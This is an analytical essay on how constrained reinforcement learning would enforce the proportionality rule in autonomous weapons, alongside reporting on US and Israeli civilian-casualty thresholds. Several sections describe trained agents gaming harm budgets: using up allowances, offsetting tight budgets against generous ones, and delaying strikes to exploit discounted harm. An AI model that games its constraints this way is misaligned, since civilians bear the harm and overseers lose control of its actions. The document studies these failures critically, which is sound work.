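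λ depends on which other targets the mission offers. As Bingham explains, it is the slope of the best achievable value plotted against the budget. In the original mission, the first unit of budget adds 10 units of advantage (from B), the next four add 5 each (from C), the three after that add 1.33 each (from D), and the ninth adds 1 (from A). Any further budget adds nothing. At a budget of 5, the slope drops from 5 to 1.33, so any λ between those two numbers leads to the same attacks. The toy rule's value of 2 lies in that range, which is why d = 5 worked. In the poor mission, the budget is more than enough to attack every target, so the slope is 0. In the rich mission, the budget runs out partway through the Cs, so the slope is 5.

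This makes the limit on one attack depend on unrelated targets, but the proportionality rule compares an attack's advantage with the harm from that same attack. The weapon doesn't attack most of the Cs in the rich mission because it can use the budget on the Bs, even though attacking a C brings the same harm and advantage as before. Article 57(3) does make other targets relevant when the attacker can choose between them to obtain a similar advantage, but the Bs and Cs aren't alternatives because each brings a separate advantage.

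### How training finds the price

A learning algorithm usually starts with a guess for λ and corrects it. In the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the rule is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_h-d)\},$$

where J_h is the expected total harm under the current policy and η sets the size of the correction.

In the rich mission, with η = 0.1 and the Lagrange multiplier on harm starting at 0, the weapon makes all six attacks and exceeds the budget by 10, so the multiplier rises to 1. The next correction raises it to 2, which matches the toy rule, and the weapon then makes exactly the attacks that the rule allows. But expected harm is still 15, which is over budget, so the algorithm keeps raising the multiplier until it reaches 5 and the weapon starts skipping Cs.

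In the poor mission, training can move the weapon away from the right behaviour in the other direction. When the harm penalty λ starts at its correct value of 2, the weapon attacks neither A nor D. This leaves the harm budget unused, so the algorithm lowers λ. Attacking D becomes worthwhile once λ is below 1.33, and attacking A does too once λ is below 1, but λ keeps falling until it reaches 0.

In *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing*, Xiao, Lv and colleagues (2019) used the same mathematics to distribute coupons to users of the payment service Alipay. They prove that total spending never rises as λ rises, so a computer can find the right λ by repeatedly halving its possible range. They also note that λ is zero if even the most expensive policy stays within the budget. This makes sense for a marketing campaign, because the company has set the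 money aside for coupons, but the proportionality rule sets aside no amount of civilian harm for a weapon to use.

The multiplier λ needed to meet a budget can differ a great deal between tasks. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the effect of capping λ. In a simulated drone task, the average cost was more than 13 times the limit with a cap of 2, but fell to 0.23 times the limit with a cap of 5. In another task, where costs were already low, a higher cap wasn't needed for safety and could reduce the reward.

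The multiplier also doesn't fully determine the policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, explains that several policies can be equally good at the optimal λ although only some of them meet the budget. In the four-attack mission with a budget of 4, the optimal λ is 5. Attacking C always, never or three times in four then gives the same value of m − λh, but only attacking three times in four uses the budget exactly. The post also shows that the best policy can depend on how likely each starting state is, which isn't so in an ordinary MDP.

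For a weapon, those probabilities include the mix of missions in training. Suppose half the training missions are poor and half are rich, and the budget of 5 applies to the average harm over both. The best policy then avoids A and D and causes an expected harm of 10 in each rich mission. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in language-model agents with limits on tokens, tool calls or steps. If training pools the limits, an agent can exceed tight budgets and offset the excess by staying under generous ones, so the paper gives each budget its own constraint. In the weapon example, pooling prevents the excessive attacks, but whether the weapon attacks D in a poor mission now depends on which other missions the designer included in training.

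### Choosing a better budget

A designer could get the right result in each mission by setting the budget to 0 in the poor mission, 5 in the original and 15 in the rich one. To find those numbers, however, someone has to know which targets will appear and judge each attack under the proportionality rule. Those judgments already produce a list of approved attacks, and the budget adds nothing to it.

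The designer could instead base the budget on average harm. If half of the missions are poor and half rich, the lawful attacks cause an average harm of 7.5, and a weapon trained with that budget makes exactly those attacks. But the right budget depends on the forecast mix of missions. If the designer keeps the budget at 7.5 and trains the weapon on a mix in which three missions in four are poor, all the available attacks together cause an average harm of only 6.75. The budget then permits every attack, and the weapon attacks A and D again.

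Fixing the multiplier at 2 and letting total harm vary with the targets would be more direct, and is close to a ratio limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead replaces the single multiplier with a network that gives each state its own.

### A cap on every attack

A fixed per-attack cap avoids the problem of the running total, because earlier attacks don't affect later ones. It is also easy to explain to a commander. But attacks A and B cause the same harm, 1, and only B is lawful, so no cap can allow B and block A.

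| Cap on h | Attacks allowed | Errors under the toy rule |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | none | forgoes B and C |
| from 1 to below 3 | A and B | attacks A, forgoes C |
| from 3 to below 4 | A, B and D | attacks A and D, forgoes C |
| 4 or more | all four | attacks A and D |

Every cap gets at least two of the four attacks wrong, and a cap of 3 gets three wrong. Combining the cap with a budget doesn't help in the poor mission, because a cap high enough to allow C also allows A and D, and both fit within a budget of 5. Armed forces have also used fixed casualty numbers, but to decide when a strike needs a higher command's approval.

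### Later harm counts for less

So far, harm has counted in full whenever it occurred. If a designer applies the usual discount factor to harm, the limit weakens as the mission goes on. At γ = 0.9 per step, harm that occurs ten steps after the start counts for 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, of its real size.

Suppose B comes at the start of the mission and C, D and A follow at steps 10, 11 and 12. Their discounted harms are 1, 1.39, 0.94 and 0.28, which add up to 3.62. A budget of 4, which was too small to cover both lawful attacks without discounting, now covers all four attacks, even though their undiscounted expected harm is 9.

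The discount is correct only if each step actually has a 10 per cent chance of ending the mission. In that case, the weapon has a 35 per cent chance of reaching step 10, and the discounted sum is the true expected harm. Otherwise the discount has no basis in the proportionality rule, which doesn't give a civilian's death less weight because it happens late in a mission.

Kurečka and colleagues allow separate discount factors for reward and cost. This lets the designer count all harm in full, but discounting harm and not advantage is dangerous. With a discount factor of 0.9 on harm alone, the effective weight on harm falls by a tenth at every step. From an initial weight of 2, it drops below 1.33 at step 4, when D becomes worth attacking, and below 1 at step 7, when A does too. A weapon that can choose when to strike therefore gains by waiting.

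Discounting also makes budgets hard to interpret. *SaFormer* (2023) used limits of 400 for discounted cost and 4,300 for undiscounted cost in its experiments. The competing methods became very unstable without discounting, so a designer may have practical reasons to keep it.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts a real-world limit into a discounted one by dividing it by 1 − γ. A limit of one dangerous action every ten steps, at γ = 0.99, becomes a budget of 0.1/0.01 = 10. The conversion assumes the danger is spread evenly over time. Harm from air strikes comes in bursts, and a single strike at step 200 could cause about 75 units of harm without exceeding that budget.

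### Reading the decision logs

A reviewer who wants to find these faults needs a log of every target the weapon considered, including those it did not attack. For each target, the log should give the harm and advantage estimates, the probability of attacking, the decision and the time step. Logs of a single mission aren't enough to test an average budget, since a mission with a harm of 5 is normal in the original example, where d = 4.

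The reviewer can divide m by h for every target to check whether the advantage the weapon requires per unit of harm changes with the supply of targets. In each mission, this threshold must lie between the highest ratio among the targets the weapon left and the lowest among those it attacked. In the original mission with d = 5, the weapon left a target with a ratio of 1.33 and attacked one with a ratio of 5, so the threshold was between 1.33 and 5. In the poor mission, it attacked every target, including one with a ratio of 1, so the threshold was at most 1. In the rich mission, it attacked some targets with a ratio of 5 and left others, so the threshold was 5. No single threshold fits both the poor and the rich mission, and the reviewer can establish this without knowing what the right threshold would be.

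Coin tosses show up in the records when targets with the same harm and advantage get different decisions, with a recorded probability between 0 and 1. According to the 2020 blog post, carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers make such decisions easier to reproduce but don't solve the problems of accountability and explanation. An investigator could replay the toss and still be unable to explain why the weapon struck one target and spared another like it.

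If the weapon has a hard budget, its refusals may cluster late in the mission. The reviewer can test whether the budget caused a refusal by rerunning the logged decision with a different remaining budget and everything else the same. If the weapon attacks in the rerun, it originally refused because of harm it had already caused elsewhere. In the system that Lamb and colleagues built, the agent receives its total and remaining budget at every turn, so this test would require changing only one input.

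Under a fixed per-attack cap, the policy attacks every target whose harm is below the cap and refuses every target above it. Two targets with equal harm but very different military advantage, like A and B, therefore always get the same decision.

To find a discounting error, the reviewer adds up each mission's logged harm without the discount and compares the average over many missions with the budget d. In the example with the late targets, the total is 9 against a budget of 4. If the designer discounted only the harm, the weapon will also accept lower ratios of advantage to harm as a mission goes on.

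## Fixed casualty numbers in military practice

US forces used fixed numbers of expected civilian deaths from soon after 2001 until 2018, and the Israeli military reportedly did so in Gaza in October 2023. These numbers resemble the caps and budgets of a constrained MDP, but the officers applying them could refuse a strike that the numbers allowed or ask a superior for permission to exceed them.

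### When a strike went to a higher command

The US number was the non-combatant casualty value. Before a strike, staff used collateral damage estimation to predict how many civilians it would kill. If the prediction was above the value, the strike commander had to ask a higher authority for approval, according to a June 2021 article in Defense Daily, a trade newspaper. That authority could be the head of the air operations centre, the head of the regional command, the defence secretary or the president. If the prediction was below the value, the commander could approve the strike alone, as Dorsey explains in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025).

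The value did not settle whether a strike was lawful. The proportionality rule applies whether one death is expected or thirty, and a general's approval doesn't make an excessive strike lawful. Wright (2012), in *'Excessive' ambiguity*, describes the estimation procedure's five levels of analysis, the last of which estimates casualties when some harm is unavoidable. Wright, who was a US military lawyer in Iraq, concludes that the procedure leaves open what counts as excessive.

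A referral threshold can work where a cap with the same number fails. Suppose that, for the four invented attacks in the earlier mission, a local commander must refer any attack with an expected harm above 3 to a higher commander. The local commander decides on A, B and D, and should approve only B. The higher commander decides on C, which has a harm of 4, and should approve it because of its large advantage. All four decisions are then correct, compared with only one under a cap of 3, provided that both commanders compare the harm with the advantage. If the local commander instead approves everything below the threshold, A and D also go ahead.

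A designer who used the casualty value as a cap for an autonomous weapon would remove both commanders' judgement. The design could keep the referral only if the weapon could reach someone who had time to answer.

### The values the US used

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped run the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that the numbers grew out of a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. On 7 October 2001 a drone found Omar leaving his house with four people around him. Gersten's team took them for bodyguards, but a lawyer at US Central Command, the headquarters for the region, said they might be civilians and stopped the strike. A few months later Central Command held a conference to set numbers in advance. Under a limit of six, a commander could then go ahead with a strike that put four possible civilians at risk without arguing with the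 lawyers.

In this account the number began as a permission, but the account is one officer's recollection, and he plainly thought lawyers had too much say. He also described the number as guidance from the president and senior commanders on how many civilian deaths they would tolerate, which is closer to a limit.

The US military kept the values secret, so most of the known ones come from officials who spoke to reporters. McDonell's opinion article *Civilian casualties are not inevitable* (2017) gives the value for Afghanistan and cites a December 2016 Associated Press report for Iraq and Syria. An earlier Military Times report, *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016), relies on defence officials and includes the Iraqi city of Ramadi.

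| Place or target | Reported value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily |
| Most targets during much of the Obama presidency, until the end of 2016 | 0 | Defense Daily |
| Parts of Ramadi and other areas of intense fighting, by April 2016 | 10 or more | Military Times |
| Iraq and Syria, December 2016 | up to 10, for a critical target | McDonell |
| Afghanistan, 2017 | 0 | McDonell |
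| Osama bin Laden | 30 | Defense Daily |
| A low-level enemy commander | usually 0 | Defense Daily |

The zero for most targets and the 10 for parts of Ramadi can both be right, because Ramadi saw some of the heaviest fighting. But Military Times also describes a value of 10 as the number of civilians an attack would probably kill, which makes it an estimate of the harm, h, rather than a limit on it. A reviewer who finds such a number in a weapon's documents should check whether it is an estimate or a limit.

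The values for bin Laden and for a low-level commander act as a limit that depends on the state, but only through the target's rank. Rank is a reasonable clue to military advantage, but it leaves out most of what the experts in Quebec wanted to know about the commander in the taxi, such as how easily the enemy could replace him.

The differences between regions have less to do with advantage. McDonell attributes the zero in Afghanistan to the damage that civilian deaths did to relations with the Afghan government. That is a political reason, and a state may use such reasons to set a stricter limit than the law requires. He links the higher number in Iraq and Syria to the Pentagon's view of Islamic State as a greater threat than the Taliban, Iraq's wish for more aggressive support, and more urban fighting. A greater threat can increase the advantage of a strike, but urban fighting by itself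 mainly increases the harm, and under the proportionality rule that is not a reason to accept more harm.

Critics made the opposite complaint about a value of zero. War on the Rocks' *Civilian Casualties, Drones, Airstrikes and the Perils of Policy* objects that a ban on strikes expected to cause any civilian casualties ignores how important the target is. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Defense Daily that the zero value went far beyond what the law requires and backfired by prolonging the campaign, which gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. This objection would be strong if the value had been a strict cap, because a cap of zero rules out every lawful strike with any expected civilian deaths.

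In practice, commanders could get the value raised. Gersten recalled waking Lloyd Austin, then the head of Central Command, in the middle of the night to ask for a value of 15. Austin told him to do what he thought best, and Gersten said Austin gave that answer "100 times out of 100". Gersten may have asked only when the strike was clearly justified, or the referral may have become a formality. Determining which would require the details of the requests, including how many civilians the strikes then killed.

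### Removal in 2018

A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that the department had removed the values from its doctrine in 2018 because "we did not find them to be either effective or useful". He did not explain how the department had measured this, and said it was generally not practical to produce statistics on whether a particular estimation tool reduced civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who had co-written a civilian casualty study for the US Joint Staff, strongly disagreed. He thought such statistics were both practical and necessary, because predicted and actual harm differed.

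Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter, had a more basic objection to the values. He said that without investigations on the ground, nobody compared predicted deaths with actual ones, so a commander had no reason to trust the prediction he was comparing with the limit. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Garlasco and his colleagues had used old census figures to estimate how many people were near a target. If a census is out of date, a strike predicted to kill 9 people may have a true expected toll of 15 and still count as under a limit of 10.

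According to Garlasco, "civilian harm mitigation" replaced the old number in doctrine, rather than a new number. This is a cycle of training, planning, casualty tracking, investigation and compensation, with the lessons going back into training. In 2021 the Pentagon was drafting a policy on civilian harm, and Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch expected it to focus on investigations and payments after the fact. These steps may reduce harm, but they don't by themselves determine when a commander should ask a superior.

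Some form of referral seems to have survived. Five years after the removal, the public radio station NHPR (2023) reported that the decision to strike could still go up the chain of command, depending on the expected number of casualties.

### The Israeli orders of October 2023

In December 2024 the New York Times published an investigation of Israel's rules for air strikes in Gaza. It drew on dozens of military documents and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and other sources, including over 25 people who had helped approve strikes. *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*, an article on the Israeli news site Ynet, describes the investigation in detail.

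In earlier operations, Israeli officers had approved most strikes only after determining that no civilians would be harmed. They sometimes accepted up to five civilian casualties and rarely ten or more. At 1 pm on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack on Israel, an order authorized mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians each. The order also covered strikes on lower-priority Hamas members. A second order, late on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. The military reportedly removed this daily limit two days later, and officers could then approve any number of strikes they considered lawful.

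The mid-ranking officers had a fixed cap of 20 civilians at risk per attack. The limit of 500 was a hard budget that reset each day. It allowed 25 strikes a day if each put 20 civilians at risk, or 100 if the average was 5. Whether an evening strike could go ahead therefore depended on how many civilians the earlier strikes that day had put at risk.

Senior officers approved some strikes on Hamas leaders knowing that each could endanger more than 100 civilians. Ynet describes these as approvals in particular cases, not as a standing limit, although together with the figure of 20 for lower-priority targets they resemble a state-dependent limit based on the target's rank.

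The military also reportedly halved the limit for low-priority strikes from November 2023. A senior officer told the New York Times that the rules had changed in October because Israel believed it faced an existential threat, with attackers still inside the country and a possible invasion from Lebanon. The state of the war can affect military advantage. For example, stopping a fighter on his way to the border was probably worth more on 7 October than a month later. It is less clear that the threat increased the advantage of every strike on a low-ranking member of Hamas, wherever he was and whatever he was doing, but a single limit applies to all those strikes.

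The Israeli military confirmed that the rules had changed after 7 October, but said its forces have "consistently been employing means and methods that adhere to the law". It said no other theatre of war was really comparable, citing the scale of the Hamas attack, the use of civilians as human shields and the tunnel network. According to Ynet, officers still had to ensure that the risk to civilians was proportionate to the target's military value, so on paper the number 20 did not replace the proportionality rule.

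Many outlets repeated the figures, but this adds little confirmation. *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, a Reuters report in The Nightly, for example, attributes the number 20 to the New York Times. Dorsey quotes a more independent source, an operator who spoke to +972 Magazine in April 2024, eight months before the New York Times investigation. He said that officers could, without special permission, bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, with 20 civilian deaths as collateral damage. The reports of a daily total all seem to go back to the New York Times.

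It is also unclear what the officers were counting. Ynet refers both to 20 "casualties" and to 20 civilians whose lives a strike could put at risk. If 20 people each have a one in four chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 5, so a limit of 20 people at risk would allow very different strikes from a limit of 20 expected deaths.

### Ceilings and allowances

The Israeli sources described the daily limit of 500 as a precaution meant to restrict the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, who with Thurnher had argued for adjustable harm thresholds in weapons, told the New York Times that mid-level officers might have understood it as a quota of deaths they were allowed to cause. The same worry applies to a per-strike number, because an officer who knows that up to 20 deaths are acceptable may stop asking whether a particular target justifies 15.

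The operator Dorsey quotes said that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist". Wright had noticed a milder version of the problem among US forces. In his experience, they relied almost exclusively on their rules of engagement (the orders that govern when troops may use force), and the army rarely trained legal advisers to apply the treaty standard first. If those rules contain a casualty number, legal advisers who start from the rules will start from that number rather than from the treaty standard.

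Dorsey also suggests a psychological mechanism, anchoring, in which people adjust their judgement around the first figure they see. An expected harm of 6 may seem moderate beside a limit of 10, even if the target is a single truck. She warns that commanders may "rubber-stamp" a strike when the calculated harm is below the limit. Separately, she objects more broadly to expressing proportionality in numbers at all.

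Deaths in Gaza are consistent with this criticism but don't establish it. In 2014 the Israeli military warned the neighbours of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior member of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, before it struck his house, and everyone got out alive. On 10 October 2023 it struck a house he was visiting without warning and killed him and 20 members of his extended family. The clearest difference between the two strikes is the missing warning, which is a question of precautions. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. That count records actual deaths, so it doesn't show how many deaths the officers had expected or whether they would have refused the same strikes under a lower limit.

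The American campaign against Islamic State is some evidence against the criticism. McDonell multiplied the 4,589 air strikes of 2016 by a value of 10 and got a theoretical maximum of 45,890 civilian deaths. Airwars had counted at least 2,831. Even if all those deaths had happened in 2016, they would be about 6 per cent of the maximum. McDonell criticises the values but accepts that the military usually expected no civilian casualties and designed its strikes to avoid them. US officers evidently did not treat 10 deaths per strike as an allowance to use up, although the true death toll may be higher than the minimum count.

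An agent in a constrained MDP has no such reluctance, as the poor mission showed. The evidence is mixed on whether officers treat a casualty ceiling as an allowance, but the mathematics implies that a weapon trained on this objective will do so whenever an additional attack brings some advantage.

### The case for a number

Defenders of casualty values think commanders need a fixed number because their own judgement is too easily swayed. Holewinski called the values a "forcing mechanism" that made the military discuss which civilian casualties were acceptable before it entered a new theatre. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, argued that commanders who rely on air power are too far from the people on the ground to understand the harm they do, so they need a check. He said that a clear limit of 1 or 5, set by senior leaders, reduces civilian harm and that higher limits let it get out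 of control.

The best figures for this view come from Afghanistan, where the United Nations mission counted 552 civilian deaths from air strikes in 2008 and 126 in 2012, when tighter rules were in force. The drop suggests that orders from the top can change what subordinates do. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the casualty value, because the fighting also changed over those four years and the rules restricted more than the number of expected deaths.

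Sending hard cases up for approval helps only if they are recognizable from the casualty estimate, because a strike with an estimate close to zero passes under almost any limit. On 17 March 2017 a US aircraft bombed two snipers on the second floor of a building in Mosul. The bomb set off explosives that, according to the Pentagon, Islamic State had placed there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would not have approved it if he had known.

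The Washington Times (2017) reported that three months before the Mosul strike, the US had changed its rules to let lower-level commanders approve strikes on Islamic State without the campaign's senior leaders. A more senior officer with the same information would have had the same false picture of the building, so the delegation does not explain that error.

Interviews and leaked orders can establish that a limit existed and how some officers understood it, but not how often it changed a decision. The people who agree to speak also may not be typical. A better test of the limit's effect would use the predicted deaths for every strike that officers considered, including the ones they refused. If officers treat a limit of 20 deaths as an allowance, many approved strikes should have predictions just below 20.

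Even that pattern would have two possible explanations. Planners might choose a smaller bomb or a different hour to bring a prediction down from 25 to 19, which is what defenders of the number hope for. They might also lower the estimate without changing the strike. Data on actual deaths would help distinguish the two, because deaths should fall along with the predictions only if planners changed the strike. Armed forces keep most records of predicted and actual deaths secret, and by Garlasco's account the US often did not collect data on the actual deaths.

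## Limits that depend on the situation

The fixed budget and the fixed per-attack cap go wrong because neither changes with the military advantage. A state-dependent limit, θ(s,a), gives each attack a in each situation s its own harm ceiling. The weapon may carry out the attack only if

$$h(s,a)\le\theta(s,a).$$

The ceilings could come from commanders or from a model trained on human judgements. For now, we assume that the weapon already has the correct ceilings. In the four-attack mission, the toy rule gives ceilings of 0.5 for A, 5 for B, 10 for C and 2 for D. Several methods can make an agent respect such ceilings, and some give much firmer guarantees than others.

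### Removing attacks above the ceiling

The simplest way to enforce these limits is for the software to compare the harm of each available attack with its ceiling before every decision and delete the attacks that exceed it. The agent then chooses from the remaining options, which always include holding fire.

| Attack | Harm h | Ceiling θ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | removed |
| B | 1 | 5 | stays |
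| C | 4 | 10 | stays |
| D | 3 | 2 | removed |

The agent attacks B and C for an advantage of 30. In the poor mission it finds only A and D and attacks neither, and in the rich mission it makes all six lawful attacks. Nobody had to forecast the targets. The policy doesn't need coin tosses either, because what remains is an ordinary MDP with fewer actions, and an ordinary MDP always has a best policy that takes one definite action in each state. Gan and Mandal note that limits that must hold with certainty at every step can often be viewed this way, as a set of safe actions for each state and time.

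Engineers call a filter of this kind a *shield*. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) explain in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* that a shield built before training can guarantee safety in both training and deployment, but that building a valid one takes expertise in the field, and a shielded policy may pursue a different objective from the original. For a weapon, this could happen if the designer added the shield only after training. The weapon might fly to D, where the shield would block the attack, and then have too little fuel to reach C. With the shield in place during training, the policy would learn that flying to D gains nothing.

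Shields for robots are hard to build because a harmless action can make a later accident unavoidable, as when a car accelerates towards a bend. A harm ceiling needs only one comparison per attack, since h(s,a) already includes all the harm expected from the attack. However, h and θ are difficult to estimate. If the weapon's map doesn't show a school, the estimate of h is too low and the shield lets the attack through.

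Some choices, such as the aim point or the moment of release, vary continuously, so the software cannot list them all. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) handles continuous actions by replacing an unsafe action with its projection onto the safe set. That suits a robot arm, where a slightly different movement is usually still useful. A weapon that shifted its aim to the closest permitted point might bomb an empty field, so it should hold fire instead.

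Linked strikes are harder to handle, because a separate ceiling for each strike would block the first strike in the two-bridge example. The designer could define the two strikes as one action with its own ceiling, but the weapon would need a way to cancel the second strike if the first missed.

### A zero budget for breaches

A designer who already has software for constrained MDPs can keep it and change what counts as cost. The new cost is 1 for each attack that breaches its ceiling and 0 for everything else, and the budget is zero:

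$$c(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } h(s,a)>\theta(s,a)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le 0 .$$

A limit on average cost normally lets good missions offset a bad one, but a limit of zero does not, because no cost is negative. If a policy has probability p of breaching a ceiling at step t, its expected cost is at least γᵗp, which is above zero whenever p is. Only policies that breach a ceiling with probability zero meet the limit, so the weapon again attacks B and C and leaves A and D alone.

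Any positive budget breaks this equivalence. With a budget of 0.1 and no discounting, the weapon would attack D in one mission out of ten. Every breach also counts as 1 against the budget, whatever its size, so the weapon would use the budget on the most valuable breach, however harmful. If the mission also offered an attack E with a harm of 50, an advantage of 60 and a ceiling of 30, the weapon would choose E instead of D in one mission out of ten. This would add an average harm of 5 per mission, as much as B and C cause together.

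The zero budget is exact in theory but hard to train with. The usual training rule lowers the multiplier λ only when the expected cost is below the budget. The expected number of breaches can't be below zero, so λ "continuously increases and never decreases", as Zhang and colleagues write.

In the four-attack mission, this causes no problem. With λ starting at 0 and η = 0.1, the weapon first makes all four attacks, including two breaches, so each correction at first raises λ by 0.2. The weapon gives up A once λ passes 1 and D once λ passes 4, after about 35 corrections. The breaches then stop, and λ no longer changes.

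A neural network that learns by trial and error will still commit occasional breaches. If one training mission in 50 contains a breach, each correction adds 0.002 on average, and after 100,000 corrections λ is about 200 higher. Suppose attacking B is lawful, but the network that predicts breaches gives it a 5 per cent chance of being one. The expected penalty for the attack is 200 × 0.05 = 10, which cancels B's entire advantage. The weapon may stop making the attack because of a small prediction error that would hardly have mattered when λ was 4.

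A large λ also makes policy updates larger, which is why Zhang and colleagues find training unstable. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already described this problem for single agents and noted that it worsens during training. Relaxing the threshold slightly may not be enough, since *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) warns that arbitrarily small thresholds can lead to policies that fail at their task.

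The multiplier can also rise without having any effect. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a one-step problem in which the multiplier grows without limit while the policy stays unsafe. The network that predicts costs does not register the unsafe action, so the agent gets no signal for reducing the cost. Likewise, if a weapon's harm model cannot detect people inside buildings, no penalty will train the weapon to avoid harming them.

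The same paper proves that the long-run average cost meets the limit if the multiplier grows more slowly than in proportion to the number of updates. This result does not bound the number of episodes that violate the limit. If a weapon made an excessive attack on every mission whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), its violation rate would tend to zero, but it would still make 1,000 excessive attacks in its first million missions.

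Zhang and colleagues avoid the multiplier by using the *epigraph form* of the problem. For the weapon, the designer picks a target for total advantage and trains the policy to reach it without exceeding any ceiling. The loss is the larger of the shortfall from the target and the worst excess of harm over a ceiling. The designer then looks for the highest target at which this loss can be reduced to zero. Attacking B and C meets a target of 30, but a target of 31 is impossible because the weapon must either fall short by 1 or attack A or D, whose harms exceed their ceilings by 0.5 and 1 respectively.

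The loss subtracts the target and doesn't multiply anything by it, so a large target does not inflate the updates. In simulations of eight tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that their method was as safe as the most cautious alternatives and performed as well as the most aggressive ones. Their small drones also completed two cooperative tasks with a 100 per cent safety rate. These results come from robot tasks where software can measure a violation directly, which is much easier than estimating civilian harm.

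The target also has a clearer meaning than λ, the exchange rate between the objective and the constraint. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that such a rate is hard to interpret when the two cannot easily be compared. Gillard sees the same difficulty in weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

### State-wise multipliers

If the whole mission shares one multiplier, a penalty large enough to stop the attack on D also magnifies any prediction error about B. A state-wise method gives each state its own multiplier, λ(s). In the four-attack mission, the multipliers could be 0 at B and C, just above 1 at A and just above 4 at D.

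*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on motion planning for self-driving cars, describes the general pattern for the best multiplier, which is zero where the constraint has no effect, finite where the agent is at the limit, and infinite where the agent can't meet the limit. A weapon that has not yet fired can always meet its ceilings by holding fire, but a missile in flight might not be able to meet them, for example if a crowd gathers around the target and there is nowhere safe to divert the missile.

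A designer cannot store a separate multiplier for every possible state, so a neural network has to supply them, and this network is difficult to train. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* describes two causes. The network generalises, so a penalty it learns for a dangerous state can spread to similar safe states. The training data also change as the policy changes, so the network can lose a penalty that is still needed. For a weapon, a penalty learned for attacking a lone tank in a village might spread to attacking a column of tanks in the same village. Once the weapon has stopped attacking lone tanks, new training data contain few such attacks, and the penalty might fade.

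The paper's own method adds a quadratic penalty that reacts to violations at once, and it trains the network to match a calculated multiplier for each state. The paper proves that the multipliers converge and that any policy the method settles on is the best feasible one. But the proof assumes that the networks can represent the required functions exactly, that the reward is concave in the policy, and that the constraint is convex in it. There is little reason to expect a weapon's neural network to satisfy these conditions.

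In tests on eight simulated tasks, the method gave the best overall balance of reward and safety. To avoid overly cautious policies, the authors raised the limit on the discounted count of violations from zero to 0.1 by default. For a weapon, a limit of 0.1 would permit a one in ten chance of an excessive attack at the next step, as long as no others were likely to follow.

*BEE* (2026) reports similar behaviour in robots that learn from human corrections. The multiplier stays near zero in states where the robot's behaviour already matches the correction and becomes large where it does not. The violation rate settles well above zero because new corrections keep introducing states in which the robot deviates from what the person wanted. That rate is acceptable for a robot with a person standing by to correct it, but a weapon that met new kinds of situation in deployment would have nobody to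 correct it in time.

### State-wise policy optimisation

Other methods build the limit into each update of the policy. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) limits the expected value of the largest cost in a run by including the largest cost so far in the state and counting only increases in it. If four attacks exceed their ceilings by 0, 3, 1 and 5, the increases are 0, 3, 0 and 2, which add up to the maximum, 5. The limit applies to the worst attack, so an agent can't offset that attack with harmless ones in the same mission.

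A policy can still offset a breach in one mission with other missions, because the guarantee concerns an expected value. If one mission in 100 contains an attack that exceeds its ceiling by 5 and the others contain no breach, the average excess is 0.05 per mission. The paper acknowledges that breaches remain possible in deployment. An expected excess of exactly zero would exclude them, but no finite test can confirm that. After 1,000 missions without a breach, a reviewer can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the breach rate is below about 0.3 per cent.

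*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, 2024) replaces the expected value with a high-probability guarantee. It treats a hard guarantee for every state as intractable in a model-free setting, where the agent has no model of what its actions will do. But for a weapon subject to the proportionality rule, someone must estimate the harm before every attack anyway. The software can compare that estimate with a ceiling before the attack happens.

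*Learn With Imagination* uses such a check as a filter, but only in training. The filter replaces unsafe actions before they happen, and the algorithm penalises the violations they would have caused, so that the policy learns to avoid them. The evaluation then runs without the filter. This makes sense for a robot that trains on real hardware, which unsafe actions could break. But a weapon can train in simulation, where nobody gets hurt, and needs the filter most when it is deployed.

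Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, agree that a budget that the agent can use up across steps is often a poor description of a limit on each step. They treat each violation as a risk that the run ends. A violation of size v multiplies the current reward and all future rewards by e^(−kv), where k sets the strictness.

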